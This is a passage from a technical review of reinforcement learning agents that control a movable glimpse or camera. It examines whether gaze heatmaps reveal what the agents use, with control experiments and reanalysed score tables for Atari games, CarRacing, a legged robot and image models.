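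Tang and colleagues found a similarly puzzling result in DoomTakeCover, where their agent selected patches on the panel at the bottom of the screen, especially the player's portrait. The portrait doesn't help with dodging fireballs, but the researchers suspect that the controller used it as a fixed point for estimating distances.

### A counterfactual test for a gaze agent

A gaze agent needs a more elaborate test than a full-frame agent, because moving an object can change both what is in the glimpse and where the agent looks next. For example, Querido and colleagues infer that their Pong agent gets the positions of both paddles from its peripheral view. In the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend, the hypothesis might be that the opponent's paddle is in the outer patch, therefore the agent has learned to represent its height, and so it chooses different joystick actions when that height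 changes. If so, moving the opponent's paddle by 30 pixels will change the agent's action probabilities more than moving a score numeral of similar size.

The researcher saves the game, the agent's memory and its random draws at some point in a rally, then runs the next 20 steps several times from that point:

| Run | Scene | Gaze | What a change in action would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unchanged | Free | None: this is the baseline |
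| B | Opponent's paddle moved | Free | The paddle matters by some route |
| C | Opponent's paddle moved | Copied from A | The paddle matters through the pixels in the glimpse |
| D | Unchanged | Copied from B | The change in gaze matters by itself |
| E | Unchanged, sharpest patch blanked | Copied from A | The agent uses fine detail at the centre |

Every run should use the joystick actions from run A, whatever the agent would have chosen, so that the scenes differ only by the intended change. At each step, the researcher records the action probabilities and compares them with the baseline:

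Δ = ½ × Σₐ | π(a in this run) − π(a in run A) |

Δ is 0 when the two probability distributions match and 1 when no action has a nonzero probability in both. Several joystick actions in Pong have the same effect, so their probabilities should be added before Δ is calculated.

If Δ is large in runs B and C but small in D, the agent responds to the sight of the paddle. If Δ is large in B and D but small in C, the paddle affects the action mainly by redirecting the gaze. Runs B and C must match on the first step, because the agent chose that gaze location before anything changed.

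Memory complicates the test. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not suit repeated interventions on recurrent agents, so each run should start from a fresh copy of the saved memory. Even then, the memory contains the paddle's old position, so the network may process a sudden jump as very fast movement. Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand" intervention for a change that accidentally alters something else relevant. Starting the change between rallies, or freezing the opponent as Blüml and colleagues do, would reduce the problem. A separate run that clears the action network's memory but leaves the glimpse unchanged would show how much the action depends on earlier looks.

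Blanking the sharpest patch leaves the same area visible in the two coarser ones, so run E tests only the use of fine detail. Testing whether the agent needs the ball at all requires erasing it from the frame before the sensor takes the glimpse. The fill should match the colour of the court, since a black square might disrupt the network merely by being unfamiliar.

One rally is weak evidence, so the comparison should cover a few hundred saved moments and several separately trained agents. Blüml and colleagues' software, HackAtari, provides more than 224 variations across over 33 Atari games, and the frozen opponent would be a good first test. If the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic keeps winning against it, the agent probably isn't using the opponent as a substitute for the ball.

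### Measuring attention object by object

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) try to address the complaint about subjectivity through measurement. They label the pixels of each object in 50 frames, add up the saliency on each object and average the totals to get a profile, such as 60% on the bricks and the rest on other objects. Because the frames stay the same throughout training, any change in the profile must come from the network.

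The researchers trained ten agents with each of four standard algorithms. In Breakout, the trained DQN and QR-DQN agents placed about 60% of their attention on the bricks, while the A2C and PPO agents placed about 20% there. This suggested that changing the bricks would affect DQN and QR-DQN more, so the researchers tested all four with bricks of a different colour. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all of their score, while A2C and PPO were almost unaffected. Changing the colours of the score display and the wall, which none of the agents attended to much, made no measurable difference.

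The second test used versions of Pong with two balls. In one version, only the first ball earned rewards, but the agents still paid some attention to the other. The researchers gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention, and swapping the balls' colours did not change their preference. Agents from the version with the unrewarded ball still sometimes played it, as expected from their attention profiles.

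So saliency can lead to correct predictions about behaviour, at least when researchers compare many agents under controlled conditions. But Beylier and colleagues say that profiles alone "cannot establish whether attended features are functionally used", and they rely on the behavioural tests to determine that.

In Beylier and colleagues' Pong experiments, attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and only late in training to the agent's own paddle, around when performance improved. An agent that still selects the score display may therefore be at an early stage of training. This would fit the explanation that the retrained ten-patch agent was trained too briefly, though that study used a different kind of agent.

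To adapt the profile to gaze, researchers would count how often each object falls inside the sharpest patch and compare that with random gaze. The agents would all have to watch the same recorded matches, choosing only where to look. The profile would still miss relations between objects, such as distances and speeds, which Beylier and colleagues acknowledge are hard to label. In Pong, an agent that watches the ball for its position and one that watches it for its speed would have the same profile.

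## Does it matter for the score where the agent looks?

A simple way to test whether a learned gaze affects the score is to replace it with a different one. Researchers usually do this by training a comparison agent, called a gaze control, whose gaze is random, stays fixed or follows a set scanning order.

Suppose an agent that always stares at the centre wins at Pong as often as one that learned where to look. The learned agent's heatmap could not then explain its success, because an agent with a very different heatmap did equally well. The heatmap would still accurately record the agent's gaze, and the agent might even use everything it saw. But people who think gaze reveals what an agent uses need to show that learned gaze scores higher than the alternatives. Even then, the higher score would not show which part of each glimpse helped.

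Researchers can test this in two ways. They can train a new agent with a different gaze from the start, which shows whether an agent can play well with that gaze. Or they can change the gaze of an already trained agent, which shows whether that agent depends on its own gaze. The results can differ, because a trained agent may depend on its gaze even if a new agent could learn to play equally well with another. Most published controls train a new agent.

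### Random gaze in three games

Querido and colleagues compared the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic with an agent that received the same kind of glimpses at random places. They trained each agent three times per game, then took the version with the best average score over 100 episodes from each run and tested it on another 100. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the three runs. The last column shows the results for a PPO agent with an LSTM that saw the whole frame.

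| Game | Learned gaze | Random gaze | Whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.82 ± 0.88 | −20.16 ± 0.11 | 19.85 ± 0.39 |
| Space Invaders | 544 ± 167 | 467 ± 51 | 813 ± 112 |
| CarRacing | 641 ± 57 | 590 ± 13 | 660 ± 24 |

In Pong, the agent with learned gaze won almost every point, while the one with random gaze lost almost every point. In the other two games, the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap is 77 points in Space Invaders (standard error about 101) and 51 points in CarRacing (standard error about 34).

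Querido and colleagues suggest that the exact gaze location matters little in Space Invaders because there are so many useful things to look at, and in CarRacing because the track fills enough of the image for almost any glimpse to help. The patch pyramid probably also makes location matter less, because its largest patch covers most of the frame wherever the agent looks (69% in CarRacing), as in Pong. Random gaze therefore mostly changes which small area the agent sees sharply.

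These results weaken the interpretation of the Space Invaders heatmap that the agent watches the lower rows of enemies on purpose. It may well watch them, but an agent that watched nothing in particular scored about as well. But three runs are too few to rule out a benefit from learned attention, and the scores of the agent that used it varied a great deal from run to run.

The control may also differ from the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic in more than gaze, because the researchers built it from their PPO agent with an LSTM instead of removing the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic's location network. They tested the best version from each run, so the CarRacing figures leave out the learned agent's decline later in training.

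### Why random gaze might fail at Pong

The Pong result may not show that the agent learned to look in the right places, because random gaze not only lands in worse places than learned gaze but also makes the view jump from frame to frame. The jumping alone could ruin play, because an agent that doesn't know where its glimpse came from can mistake a shift in its view for movement of the ball.

This explanation is an inference that Querido and colleagues did not test. It is plausible because the random agent's outer patch always covered most of the court, so both paddles and the ball were often in view, though blurred.

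*Learning Actions and Control of Focus of Attention with a Log-Polar-like Sensor* (Göransson and Krueger, 2023) describes a related difficulty. The researchers trained Atari agents to move a point of focus while learning to play, and report detailed results for Breakout. At first, the agents seemed to learn nothing. The researchers' explanation is that a movable focus turns each game state into many different inputs, one for each place the agent might be looking, until the agent learns to control its gaze. One agent barely improved for about 40,000 episodes, then improved almost as fast as an agent that saw the whole frame.

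An agent with random gaze never gets past that first stage, because its gaze never settles. However, Göransson and Krueger point out that the agents also had more actions to learn, which could have slowed them down. They trained no agents with random or fixed gaze to separate the two causes.

The learned agent's view jumps too, because the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic samples its gaze with noise, and this complicates the explanation. If random gaze is uniform over the frame, it moves the outer patch up and down with a standard deviation of about 23 pixels. The learned agent's noise moves that patch by about 20 pixels if the published setting of 0.1 is a variance, or about 10 if it is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the learned agent mastered Pong with an outer view almost as unsteady as the random agent's, so the jumping of that patch could hardly explain a 40-point difference. Even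 then, the sharpest patch would have jumped about 1.7 times as far under random gaze.

The experiments lack a control agent with its gaze fixed at the centre of the frame. Such a control would be especially useful in Pong, where the learned gaze stays slightly above the middle. If the fixed-gaze agent also scored about 20, learning where to look would have contributed little beyond keeping the glimpse still. If it lost, the small upward shift or the gaze's movements would have to matter.

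A second control could choose a random location at the start of each game and hold it until the end. Its gaze would be steady but uninformed. If it scored much higher than a control whose gaze jumps on every step, that would be good evidence that jumping caused much of the harm.

### Scanned and fixed windows in 26 games

Shang and Ryoo included fixed gaze among the controls when they tested SUGARL, which is penalised during training for views that don't reveal its own actions. They trained agents on 26 Atari games with five random seeds each, using windows of 20×20, 30×30 and 50×50 pixels on an 84×84 frame. One control placed the window at random on every step, another scanned the frame from left to right and top to bottom, and three kept the window at the centre, the upper left or the bottom right.

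SUGARL scored higher overall than all the moving and fixed controls at every window size. But with 50×50 windows, its lead over the fixed centre and the fixed bottom-right corner was fairly small. Shang and Ryoo's explanation is that the most valuable information in Atari games is usually in those places. With smaller windows, a fixed view misses more of the game, and SUGARL's lead was large.

With 50×50 windows, learning where to look seems to more than double the score when compared only with random gaze, but it adds much less when compared with a window that never moves. Much of the gain over random gaze could therefore come from avoiding a constantly changing view.

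Scanning covers the whole frame and is more predictable than random gaze, but with 50×50 windows it doesn't show the agent more of the frame at a time. SUGARL's stitched memory combines the last three windows, and neighbouring windows of this size overlap heavily. If the window positions are evenly spaced, three successive windows in the scan cover about 59% of the frame on average, compared with about 63% for three random ones. Shang and Ryoo describe scanning as providing the most information for this memory, which is roughly true of small windows but not of large ones.

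Shang and Ryoo usually let SUGARL's window jump to any of 16 positions, but they also tested a version in which it could move only to a neighbouring position. With 50×50 windows, this restriction raised the score from 0.805 to 0.945, where 1 is the score of a DQN that sees the full frame. With 30×30 windows, it lowered the score from 0.810 to 0.745. They conclude that a large window benefits from the steadier view, while a small window has to reach the right place quickly.

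The results with soft actor-critic, the other learning algorithm that Shang and Ryoo tried on Atari, favour learned gaze more strongly. None of these agents had a peripheral view:

| Window | Learned gaze | Learned gaze without the penalty | Random gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20×20 | 0.424 | 0.300 | 0.155 |
| 30×30 | 0.730 | 0.307 | 0.104 |
| 50×50 | 0.785 | 0.504 | 0.134 |

Even without the penalty, agents with learned gaze scored two to four times as high as agents with random gaze. The DQN version's much smaller advantage without the penalty therefore doesn't reflect a general limit on how well agents can learn where to look from the game score.

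Scores with random windows hardly change with window size, although a 50×50 window shows six times as much of the frame as a 20×20 one. If missing information were the main problem, the larger window should have helped. This fits the idea that an unpredictable view is harmful in itself, but the evidence is indirect, since soft actor-critic may have had other trouble learning from such views. Random 50×50 windows scored almost three times as high with DQN as with soft actor-critic.

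Random gaze also lowers scores less in some tasks than in others. Shang and Ryoo tested six tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, in which simulated bodies learn to walk, swim or balance a pole. With 30×30 windows, agents with learned gaze scored 0.717, those with random gaze scored 0.591 (82% of the learned-gaze score), and those with scanned gaze scored 0.566.

Their robot tasks had stronger fixed controls, because people chose where to put the cameras. SUGARL controlled a movable camera while a simulated arm learned to manipulate objects. Shang and Ryoo compared it with three fixed cameras and with one mounted on the robot's hand, which moved with the hand and needed no gaze policy:

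| Task | Best learned camera | Best fixed camera | Camera on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a table | 74.1 | 49.4 | 16.1 |
| Open a door | 291.0 | 240.6 | 114.6 |
| Fit a nut | 108.6 | 49.9 | 102.9 |
| Lift a block | 107.2 | 122.6 | 233.9 |
| Stack blocks | 32.4 | 14.7 | 73.0 |

The table shows the best of several SUGARL versions for each task, which favours the learned camera. Even so, the camera on the hand scored about twice as high on the two block tasks. When the important object is always near the hand, following the hand is a good gaze policy and needs no training. If a learned camera also followed the hand, its heatmap would look purposeful, but a camera mounted on the wrist would provide the same views.

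### A robot that does not need to look

Another way to test a learned gaze is to let the agent control its camera but remove its reason to look. *LEAP* (Gökbakan, Caron and Souères, September 2026) did this with a simulated four-legged robot that controlled its movement and a camera that could pan and tilt. The robot had to cross dangerous ground to reach a goal whose location it didn't know. It was rewarded for progress towards the goal and penalised for falling and taking time, but it got no reward for looking.

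Gökbakan and colleagues argue that an image network adapts to the views it usually receives, so an unfamiliar view lowers the score at first even if it contains useful information. An agent may then never discover that looking around is worthwhile. Their system reduces this problem by converting each depth image into a map of the ground around the robot, where a pit appears in the same place whichever way the camera was pointing.

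They trained four versions, each with five random seeds, and tested them on 100 new layouts of each of five terrains. The first had a camera fixed straight ahead. The second swept its camera from side to side and up and down on a preset schedule. The third learned to control its camera. The fourth also controlled its camera, but received complete maps of the ground and the goal. The table shows how often each reached the goal:

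| Terrain | Fixed | Swept | Learned | Given maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 5.8% | 68.4% | 86.5% | 94.9% |
| Crests | 2.5% | 79.1% | 93.8% | 98.3% |
| Pillars | 97.7% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Bridges | 36.6% | 85.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |
| Decoys | 29.9% | 62.6% | 89.5% | 95.3% |
| Mean | 34.5% | 74.2% | 92.7% | 97.3% |

A fixed camera was enough among the pillars, because the obstacles stood at eye level and the camera turned with the robot. On the islands and crests, the robot had to find narrow crossings below the camera's level view, so the robot with a fixed camera nearly always failed.

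The learned version mostly pointed its camera forward and down, so the comparison with a level camera doesn't show how much of its success came from moving the camera and how much from a good downward angle. The missing control is a camera fixed at that angle, like the missing centre-gaze control in Pong. It would probably miss some goals, because the goal marker floated at a random height, but it might do far better than 34.5%.

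Sweeping the camera covered more ground, but not when the robot needed to see it. The robot's detailed map loses half its evidence about an unseen spot in roughly one second, while a full sideways sweep takes 12 seconds. A robot could look at a bridge and lose much of the detail from its map by the time it crossed. The designers chose that rate of loss, so a map that kept evidence longer might narrow the gap between swept and learned gaze.

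The version with complete maps is the most useful for interpreting heatmaps. It could move its camera as freely as the learned version, but its gaze drifted to one corner of the camera's range and stayed there. This supports Gökbakan and colleagues' claim that the learned version looked around because it needed the information, not simply because it could move its camera.

It also shows that a bright spot can be misleading. The version of the robot with maps reached its goal 97.3% of the time, and its heatmap would have one intense spot in a corner. The camera could rest there because the robot needed nothing it recorded. A small habitual movement in one direction would be enough to carry the camera to its limit if there was no pressure to correct it. Someone who saw only the heatmap and the success rate, though, might conclude that something important lay in that direction.

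The same test would be easy to run on the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic. Researchers could train it on Pong with the positions of the ball and paddles as extra inputs, and let it choose where to look. If its gaze still settled slightly above the middle, that position would be poor evidence that the original agent needed to look there.

### Giving one model another model's gaze

Training an agent with a different gaze changes both what it learns from and what it sees during the test. Hassler and colleagues separated these effects in October 2026 with FoAViS, their system for still images. For each dataset, they trained three models with a learned gaze and three with a random gaze. Every model took four looks at each image.

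Hassler and colleagues then ran the models with learned gaze on the test images, recorded where they looked, and made the models from random training look at the same places. This gave the models from random training good locations at test time without their having learned to choose them. The researchers also tested simple rules, including one that used the same triangular pattern of looks for every image.

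ImageNet is a test of naming the main object in a photograph. In the other two datasets, ADE20K and COCO-Stuff, the model labels every pixel, and the score is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions:

| Gaze in training | Gaze in the test | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K overlap | COCO-Stuff overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 63.7% | 21.8% | 23.2% |
| Random | Triangle | 65.0% | 22.6% | 24.2% |
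| Random | Learned | 66.3% | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Learned | Random | 63.3% | 21.7% | 23.4% |
| Learned | Triangle | 65.3% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Learned | Learned | 68.5% | 24.3% | 24.9% |

On ImageNet, learned gaze raises accuracy by 4.8 percentage points over random gaze. Choosing better locations at test time gives 2.6 of those points to a model trained with random gaze. The other 2.2 require training the model with the learned gaze.

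Training with learned gaze gives no advantage if the test uses random gaze. The model then scores 63.3%, compared with 63.7% without that training. So the training adapted the model to the views it would receive, rather than simply making it better at recognising images.

This matters for tests that swap the gaze of a finished agent. Replacing random gaze with learned gaze raises accuracy by 2.6 points in a model trained on random locations, but by 5.2 points in one trained with learned gaze. Giving the second model random gaze would therefore lower its accuracy by 5.2 points, which would show that it depends on its gaze. But about half of that drop would come from the model's adaptation to its usual views rather than from worse locations.

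With models trained on random locations, the triangle did about as well as the learned gaze at labelling every pixel, scoring 24.2% against 24.1% on COCO-Stuff. The triangle doesn't depend on what is in the image, so the learned gaze's advantage over random gaze on this task may come mainly from spreading the looks sensibly. On ImageNet, where the main object can be in different places, the learned gaze did better than the triangle.

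Where the model looked mattered most when the useful information was small and easy to miss. Hassler and colleagues also had models find one handwritten digit among five letters. After four looks, models with random gaze got 90.6% right, and models with learned gaze got 99.4%.

Hassler and colleagues suggest that training with learned gaze helps because the model learns from more informative views and because its memory may get better at combining views of meaningful places. A third possibility is that any regular gaze is easier to learn from than a random one. They used the triangle only to test models trained with other kinds of gaze. Training a model with the triangle from the start would show how much regularity alone helps.

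A learned gaze can be useful without being the only one that works. Hassler and colleagues compared models trained on the same task from different random starts. Given the same image and the same previous looks, the models' preferred next locations were on average at least 20% of the image's width apart. The three ImageNet models still had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

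Repeating the transfer experiment in Pong would take more work, because a recorded gaze soon stops fitting the game: the ball can take a different path once the second agent makes a different move. The first agent's location network would have to run live, with its own features and memory, while the second agent's action network controlled the paddle. If an action network trained with a fixed central gaze played equally well with the learned gaze and the central one, the learned locations would add nothing for it. If the original action network also kept winning with its gaze fixed at the centre, the position and movements of its learned gaze would not explain why it wins.

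## How scores change with glimpse size and number of patches

A glimpse that covers most of the screen shows nearly the same thing wherever it moves, so the agent's choice of where to look matters less than it would with a small glimpse. Glimpse size therefore affects both the agent's score and how much a heatmap of its gaze can reveal.

### The sweep and the full-frame baselines

Querido and colleagues trained the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic with 30 combinations of glimpse size and number of patches on each Atari game, and with 18 on CarRacing. They ran each combination three times, for 15 million steps on Pong, 20 million on Space Invaders and 5 million on CarRacing.

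The largest patch has to fit inside the frame, so adding patches means shrinking the sharp centre. On an Atari frame, which is 160 pixels wide, the largest possible glimpse size is 160 with one patch, 80 with two, 40 with three and 20 with four.

When Querido and colleagues varied the glimpse size, they also changed the number of convolutional layers and the size and spacing of their filters to suit each size. They found that the filter settings can affect the score significantly, so some differences between neighbouring glimpse sizes may come from the network rather than the glimpse size.

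For comparison, they trained PPO agents that saw the whole frame. One kind received the last four frames at once, and the other received one frame at a time and had an LSTM. On the Atari games they tried both with the original frame and with a frame shrunk to 84×84 pixels. All scores from this work are averages over three runs, with the standard deviation across runs after the ± sign:

| Full-frame agent | Pong | Space Invaders | CarRacing |
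|---|---|---|---|
| Four frames, original size | 20.83 ± 0.13 | 2,222 ± 201 | 824 ± 8 |
| Four frames, shrunk | 20.98 ± 0.02 | 2,013 ± 245 | – |
| LSTM, original size | 19.85 ± 0.39 | 813 ± 112 | 660 ± 24 |
| LSTM, shrunk | 20.00 ± 0.31 | 1,078 ± 246 | – |

The LSTM made little difference to the agent's score in Pong but lowered it by about half or more in Space Invaders. Querido and colleagues suggest that the LSTM failed to store information such as the speed and direction of objects, which four successive frames show directly.

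### Pong and the width of the view

In the table of Pong scores, all glimpses in a row have the same outer width. The sharpest patch spans the full width of the glimpse in the one-patch column, half of it with two patches, a quarter with three and an eighth with four.

| Outer width | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 6.95 ± 10.89 | 6.64 ± 21.14 | 19.82 ± 0.88 | −15.77 ± 4.82 |
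| 150 | −19.32 ± 1.38 | | | |
| 140 | −19.36 ± 1.47 | −6.99 ± 22.80 | | |
| 130 | −20.19 ± 0.03 | | | |
| 120 | −20.06 ± 0.05 | −20.27 ± 0.18 | −11.80 ± 9.05 | |
| 110 | −20.22 ± 0.08 | | | |
| 100 | −20.24 ± 0.11 | −17.17 ± 5.20 | | |
| 90 | −19.90 ± 0.36 | | | |
| 80 | −20.28 ± 0.05 | −20.19 ± 0.07 | −20.12 ± 0.10 | −20.23 ± 0.08 |
| 70 | −18.88 ± 1.08 | | | |
| 60 | −20.16 ± 0.09 | −17.52 ± 2.43 | | |
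| 50 | −19.80 ± 0.56 | | | |
| 40 | −20.19 ± 0.11 | −20.17 ± 0.16 | −20.35 ± 0.39 | |
| 30 | −20.17 ± 0.17 | | | |
| 20 | −20.11 ± 0.25 | −20.24 ± 0.09 | | |
| 10 | −20.23 ± 0.06 | | | |

Only three settings have a positive average: one patch at glimpse size 160, two at 80 and three at 40. All three span the full width of the frame. Querido and colleagues compare their results by glimpse size and number of patches, so grouping them by outer width is a reanalysis of their figures. This pattern was identified after the results were known, and nobody has tested it on new runs.

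At a fixed glimpse size, the score rose sharply when an added patch widened the view to 160 pixels. With a glimpse size of 40, the agent scored −20.19 with one patch (a 40-pixel view), −20.19 with two (80 pixels) and 19.82 with three (160 pixels). With a glimpse size of 80, adding a second patch widened the view to 160 pixels, and the average score rose from −20.28 to 6.64.

The averages hide large differences between runs. With two patches and a glimpse size of 80, the agent reached about +19 in two runs and lost badly in the third. With one patch and a glimpse size of 160, two of the three runs were still improving when training ended. The figures for that setting are consistent with one run scoring near +19 and two scoring just above zero.

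The narrower setting of two patches at glimpse size 70 also produced one winning run. Pong scores range from −21 to +21, so its average of −6.99 and standard deviation of 22.80 are possible only if one run averaged about +19 and the other two about −20. The same reasoning rules out a winning run in every other setting with a negative average.

The table below counts winning runs instead of averaging scores across runs. A run counts as a win if its average score was about +19 or more. The middle columns show how far the largest patch can move before it reaches the edge of the frame, and how much of the frame is inside the patch wherever the agent looks.

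| Outer width | Sideways movement | Vertical movement | Always in view | Winning runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0 pixels | 50 pixels | 52% | 6 of 12 |
| 150 | 10 | 60 | 38% | 0 of 3 |
| 140 | 20 | 70 | 25% | 1 of 6 |
| 130 | 30 | 80 | 15% | 0 of 3 |
| 120 | 40 | 90 | 7% | 0 of 9 |
| 110 or less | 50 or more | 100 or more | 2% or less | 0 of 57 |

Half the runs with a full-width view won, compared with one in 78 of the others. But a full-width view was not enough by itself, since the agent with random gaze also had one, with three patches at glimpse size 40, and lost nearly every point.

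The agent lost heavily in all three runs with the 150-pixel patch, even though that patch contains columns 10 to 149 wherever the agent looks, and those include the columns of both paddles. The patch can miss only ten more rows at the top or bottom than a 160-pixel patch can. These results count against the obvious explanation that the agent needs to see both paddles at once.

The full-width patch may help because it cannot move sideways. If the published noise setting of 0.1 is a variance, random sampling would move a 150-pixel patch from one end of its 10-pixel range to the other on about a third of steps, even if the mean gaze position stayed in the middle. The action network could respond to each jump as if the ball had moved. This cannot be the whole explanation, because one run won with an outer patch that could jump by 20 pixels. Different convolutional layers or slower learning might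 also account for the difference in scores between 150-pixel and 160-pixel patches.

A simple test would be to train the agent with a single 150-pixel patch and its gaze fixed at the centre. If it won, the moving view probably caused the earlier losses. If it still lost, the more likely cause would be the missing strips at the edges or the network itself.

Some agents can play Pong well without seeing the full width of the screen. Gilmour and colleagues' masked-screen agent reached the top score while seeing a third of the screen at a time. In *Application of Deep Q-learning for Vision Control on Atari Environments*, Öhman (2021) also trained agents that controlled a movable view. A recurrent version played Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders almost optimally with 35% of the screen visible, and still did well with 13%. If the visible area had the same proportions as the screen, a 35% view would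 span 59% of the screen's width, too little to show both Pong paddles at once, since they are 75% of the width apart.

Both of those agents learned with versions of DQN, whereas the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic uses PPO and adds fixed random noise to its gaze. Its dependence on a wide view probably comes from its design or training rather than from the game.

When Querido and colleagues shrank the Pong frame to 84×84 before taking glimpses, the agent never learned to win with a glimpse smaller than 84×84. They suggest that shrinking the frame and then shrinking the outer patches again removed too much detail.

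### Why width was not enough with four patches

Four patches at glimpse size 20 also span the whole frame, but this setting scored −15.77, and no single run can have averaged better than about −10. The cause is probably poor resolution, since a ball only a few pixels across would nearly disappear when the sensor shrinks the 160-pixel patch to 20×20. Each value then represents 64 pixels of the frame, compared with 16 in the three-patch version.

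More detail did not always raise the score either. A single 160-pixel patch contains, at full sharpness, every pixel the sensor uses to build the three-patch glimpse, yet the agent using it scored 13 points lower on average. The three-patch agent had no more information about the current frame, but the task may have been easier to learn with 4,800 input values per step instead of 25,600. With three runs per setting, though, the order of the three positive averages is uncertain.

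### What the width implies for the Pong heatmap

With a single 160-pixel patch, gaze location has almost no effect on what the agent sees. The frame has 33,600 possible gaze locations, but the patch cannot move sideways and has only 51 possible heights, so the agent can get only 51 different views. A bright spot on the left of this agent's heatmap would not mean that the agent took its information from the left, because a spot on the right at the same height would correspond to exactly the same pixels.

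The agent behind the published Pong heatmap used three patches with a glimpse size of 40. It could move the two smaller patches sideways but not the largest, the only one wide enough to contain both paddles. Without that patch, the agent lost every run.

The bright centre of this heatmap is therefore a poor guide to where the agent gets its information. It marks the middle of the pyramid, but at least some of the information the agent needs probably comes from the edges. This agrees with what Querido and colleagues inferred about peripheral vision, and adds some experimental support, because removing the outer patch is a form of ablation. The evidence is still indirect, since the agents without the outer patch learned from scratch, and we cannot tell from their failure which parts of that patch a trained agent uses.

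### Space Invaders: a gradual rise

In Space Invaders, wider views also went with higher scores, but without the sharp divide between winning and losing:

| Outer width | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 607 ± 288 | 341 ± 26 | 544 ± 167 | 378 ± 29 |
| 150 | 338 ± 60 | | | |
| 140 | 347 ± 99 | 296 ± 36 | | |
| 130 | 265 ± 54 | | | |
| 120 | 273 ± 114 | 350 ± 10 | 212 ± 35 | |
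| 110 | 340 ± 78 | | | |
| 100 | 257 ± 77 | 218 ± 62 | | |
| 90 | 214 ± 24 | | | |
| 80 | 191 ± 27 | 195 ± 27 | 229 ± 28 | 253 ± 14 |
| 70 | 187 ± 19 | | | |
| 60 | 215 ± 14 | 208 ± 7 | | |
| 50 | 191 ± 22 | | | |
| 40 | 163 ± 14 | 191 ± 31 | 194 ± 31 | |
| 30 | 170 ± 21 | | | |
| 20 | 204 ± 23 | 209 ± 33 | | |
| 10 | 188 ± 33 | | | |

The four full-width settings averaged 468 points, those with outer widths from 100 to 150 pixels averaged 290, and narrower ones averaged 200. Below about 90 pixels, neither width nor sharpness made much difference, and an agent with a 10-pixel view scored about as well as one with an 80-pixel view.

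There are exceptions. Two patches at glimpse size 80 span the whole frame but scored 341, no better than two patches at 60, which span only 120 pixels. Querido and colleagues could not explain why the score fell by almost half between one full-width patch and two. The drop may be due to chance, because the one-patch runs had a standard deviation of 288 and the difference of 266 points is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

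Scores at the full-width settings also differed more from one another than in CarRacing or the losing half of the Pong table, so comparisons between any two of these settings need caution. The broad trend across 30 settings is more reliable than any one comparison because it does not depend on a single group of three runs.

### CarRacing: a blurred view is often enough

On CarRacing's 96×96 frame, agents coped with much narrower views:

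| Outer width | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 660 ± 69 | 545 ± 132 | 472 ± 296 |
| 90 | 607 ± 40 | | |
| 80 | 535 ± 73 | 641 ± 57 | 564 ± 56 |
| 70 | 259 ± 274 | | |
| 60 | 546 ± 40 | 347 ± 243 | |
| 50 | 361 ± 73 | | |
| 40 | 486 ± 10 | 375 ± 165 | 510 ± 71 |
| 30 | 33 ± 82 | | |
| 20 | 153 ± 75 | 146 ± 48 | |
| 10 | 129 ± 94 | | |

With a glimpse size of 10, the score was 129 for one patch, 146 for two and 510 for three. The sharp centre stayed the same, so the improvement came from the blurred surroundings. Single patches covering the same widths (10, 20 and 40 pixels) scored 129, 153 and 486. Showing the surroundings sharply instead of coarsely made no measurable difference at these widths.

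The agent with three patches at glimpse size 10 received 300 values per step, about 3% of the number in the full frame, yet reached 77% of the score of the full-frame agent with an LSTM. A heatmap of its gaze would mark the location of a sharp patch that covers about 1% of the frame, but a sharp patch of that size was nearly useless on its own.

Scores do not rise steadily with patch width. An agent with a single 70-pixel patch averaged 259 in the test, much less than one with a 40-pixel patch. But the 70-pixel agent's best average over 100 episodes during training was 747. Querido and colleagues do not explain why some CarRacing agents did so much worse in the test than in training. Such drops make small differences in the table hard to interpret.

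Which glimpse size appears best depends on whether agents are compared by test score or training score. By test score, the best size was 40 with two patches and 20 with three, and neither spans the whole frame. By training score, the full-width glimpse was best for every number of patches, scoring 815 with one patch, 749 with two and 701 with three.

### Does the agent match one that sees everything?

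Querido and colleagues conclude that their agent "can match the performance of PPO+LSTM in two of the three games tested", Pong and CarRacing. The comparison is convincing for Pong, where the two agents average 19.82 and 19.85 and both win nearly every point.

In CarRacing, the glimpse agent scored 641 and PPO with an LSTM scored 660. The standard error of that difference is about 36 points, and with three runs each, the true gap could be around 100 points in either direction. The best full-frame result was 824, from PPO with four frames, and the glimpse agent scored 22% below it.

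The choice of baseline matters most in Space Invaders. The agent scores 544 points, which is 33% below PPO with an LSTM and the original frame (813), about 50% below PPO with an LSTM and a shrunk frame (1,078), and about 75% below PPO with four frames (2,222).

Querido and colleagues used the LSTM version with the original frame as a baseline because their agent also has LSTMs and takes its glimpses from the original frame. This baseline therefore comes closest to isolating the effect of a limited view. It is less suitable for their main question, whether an agent with limited vision can reach state-of-the-art performance. That question requires a comparison with the strongest full-frame agent, and their agent falls short of it on Space Invaders.

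They also point out that the glimpse agent read 86% fewer pixels than the LSTM baseline in Space Invaders. But the LSTM agent with the shrunk frame read only about 47% more values than the glimpse agent and scored twice as high. Of the glimpse's 4,800 values, 800 are redundant, because the middle of each larger patch shows the same area as the next smaller patch, less sharply. Hassler and colleagues note a similar overlap in FoAViS, which reduces the number of unique pixels it receives.

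The glimpse agent's network was modestly smaller than that of PPO with an LSTM. It had about 1.7 million trainable parameters on Atari, compared with 2.0 million, and about 2.2 million on CarRacing, compared with 2.5 million. Its parameter count depends on the size of the glimpse, not the frame, so the difference would grow with larger images.

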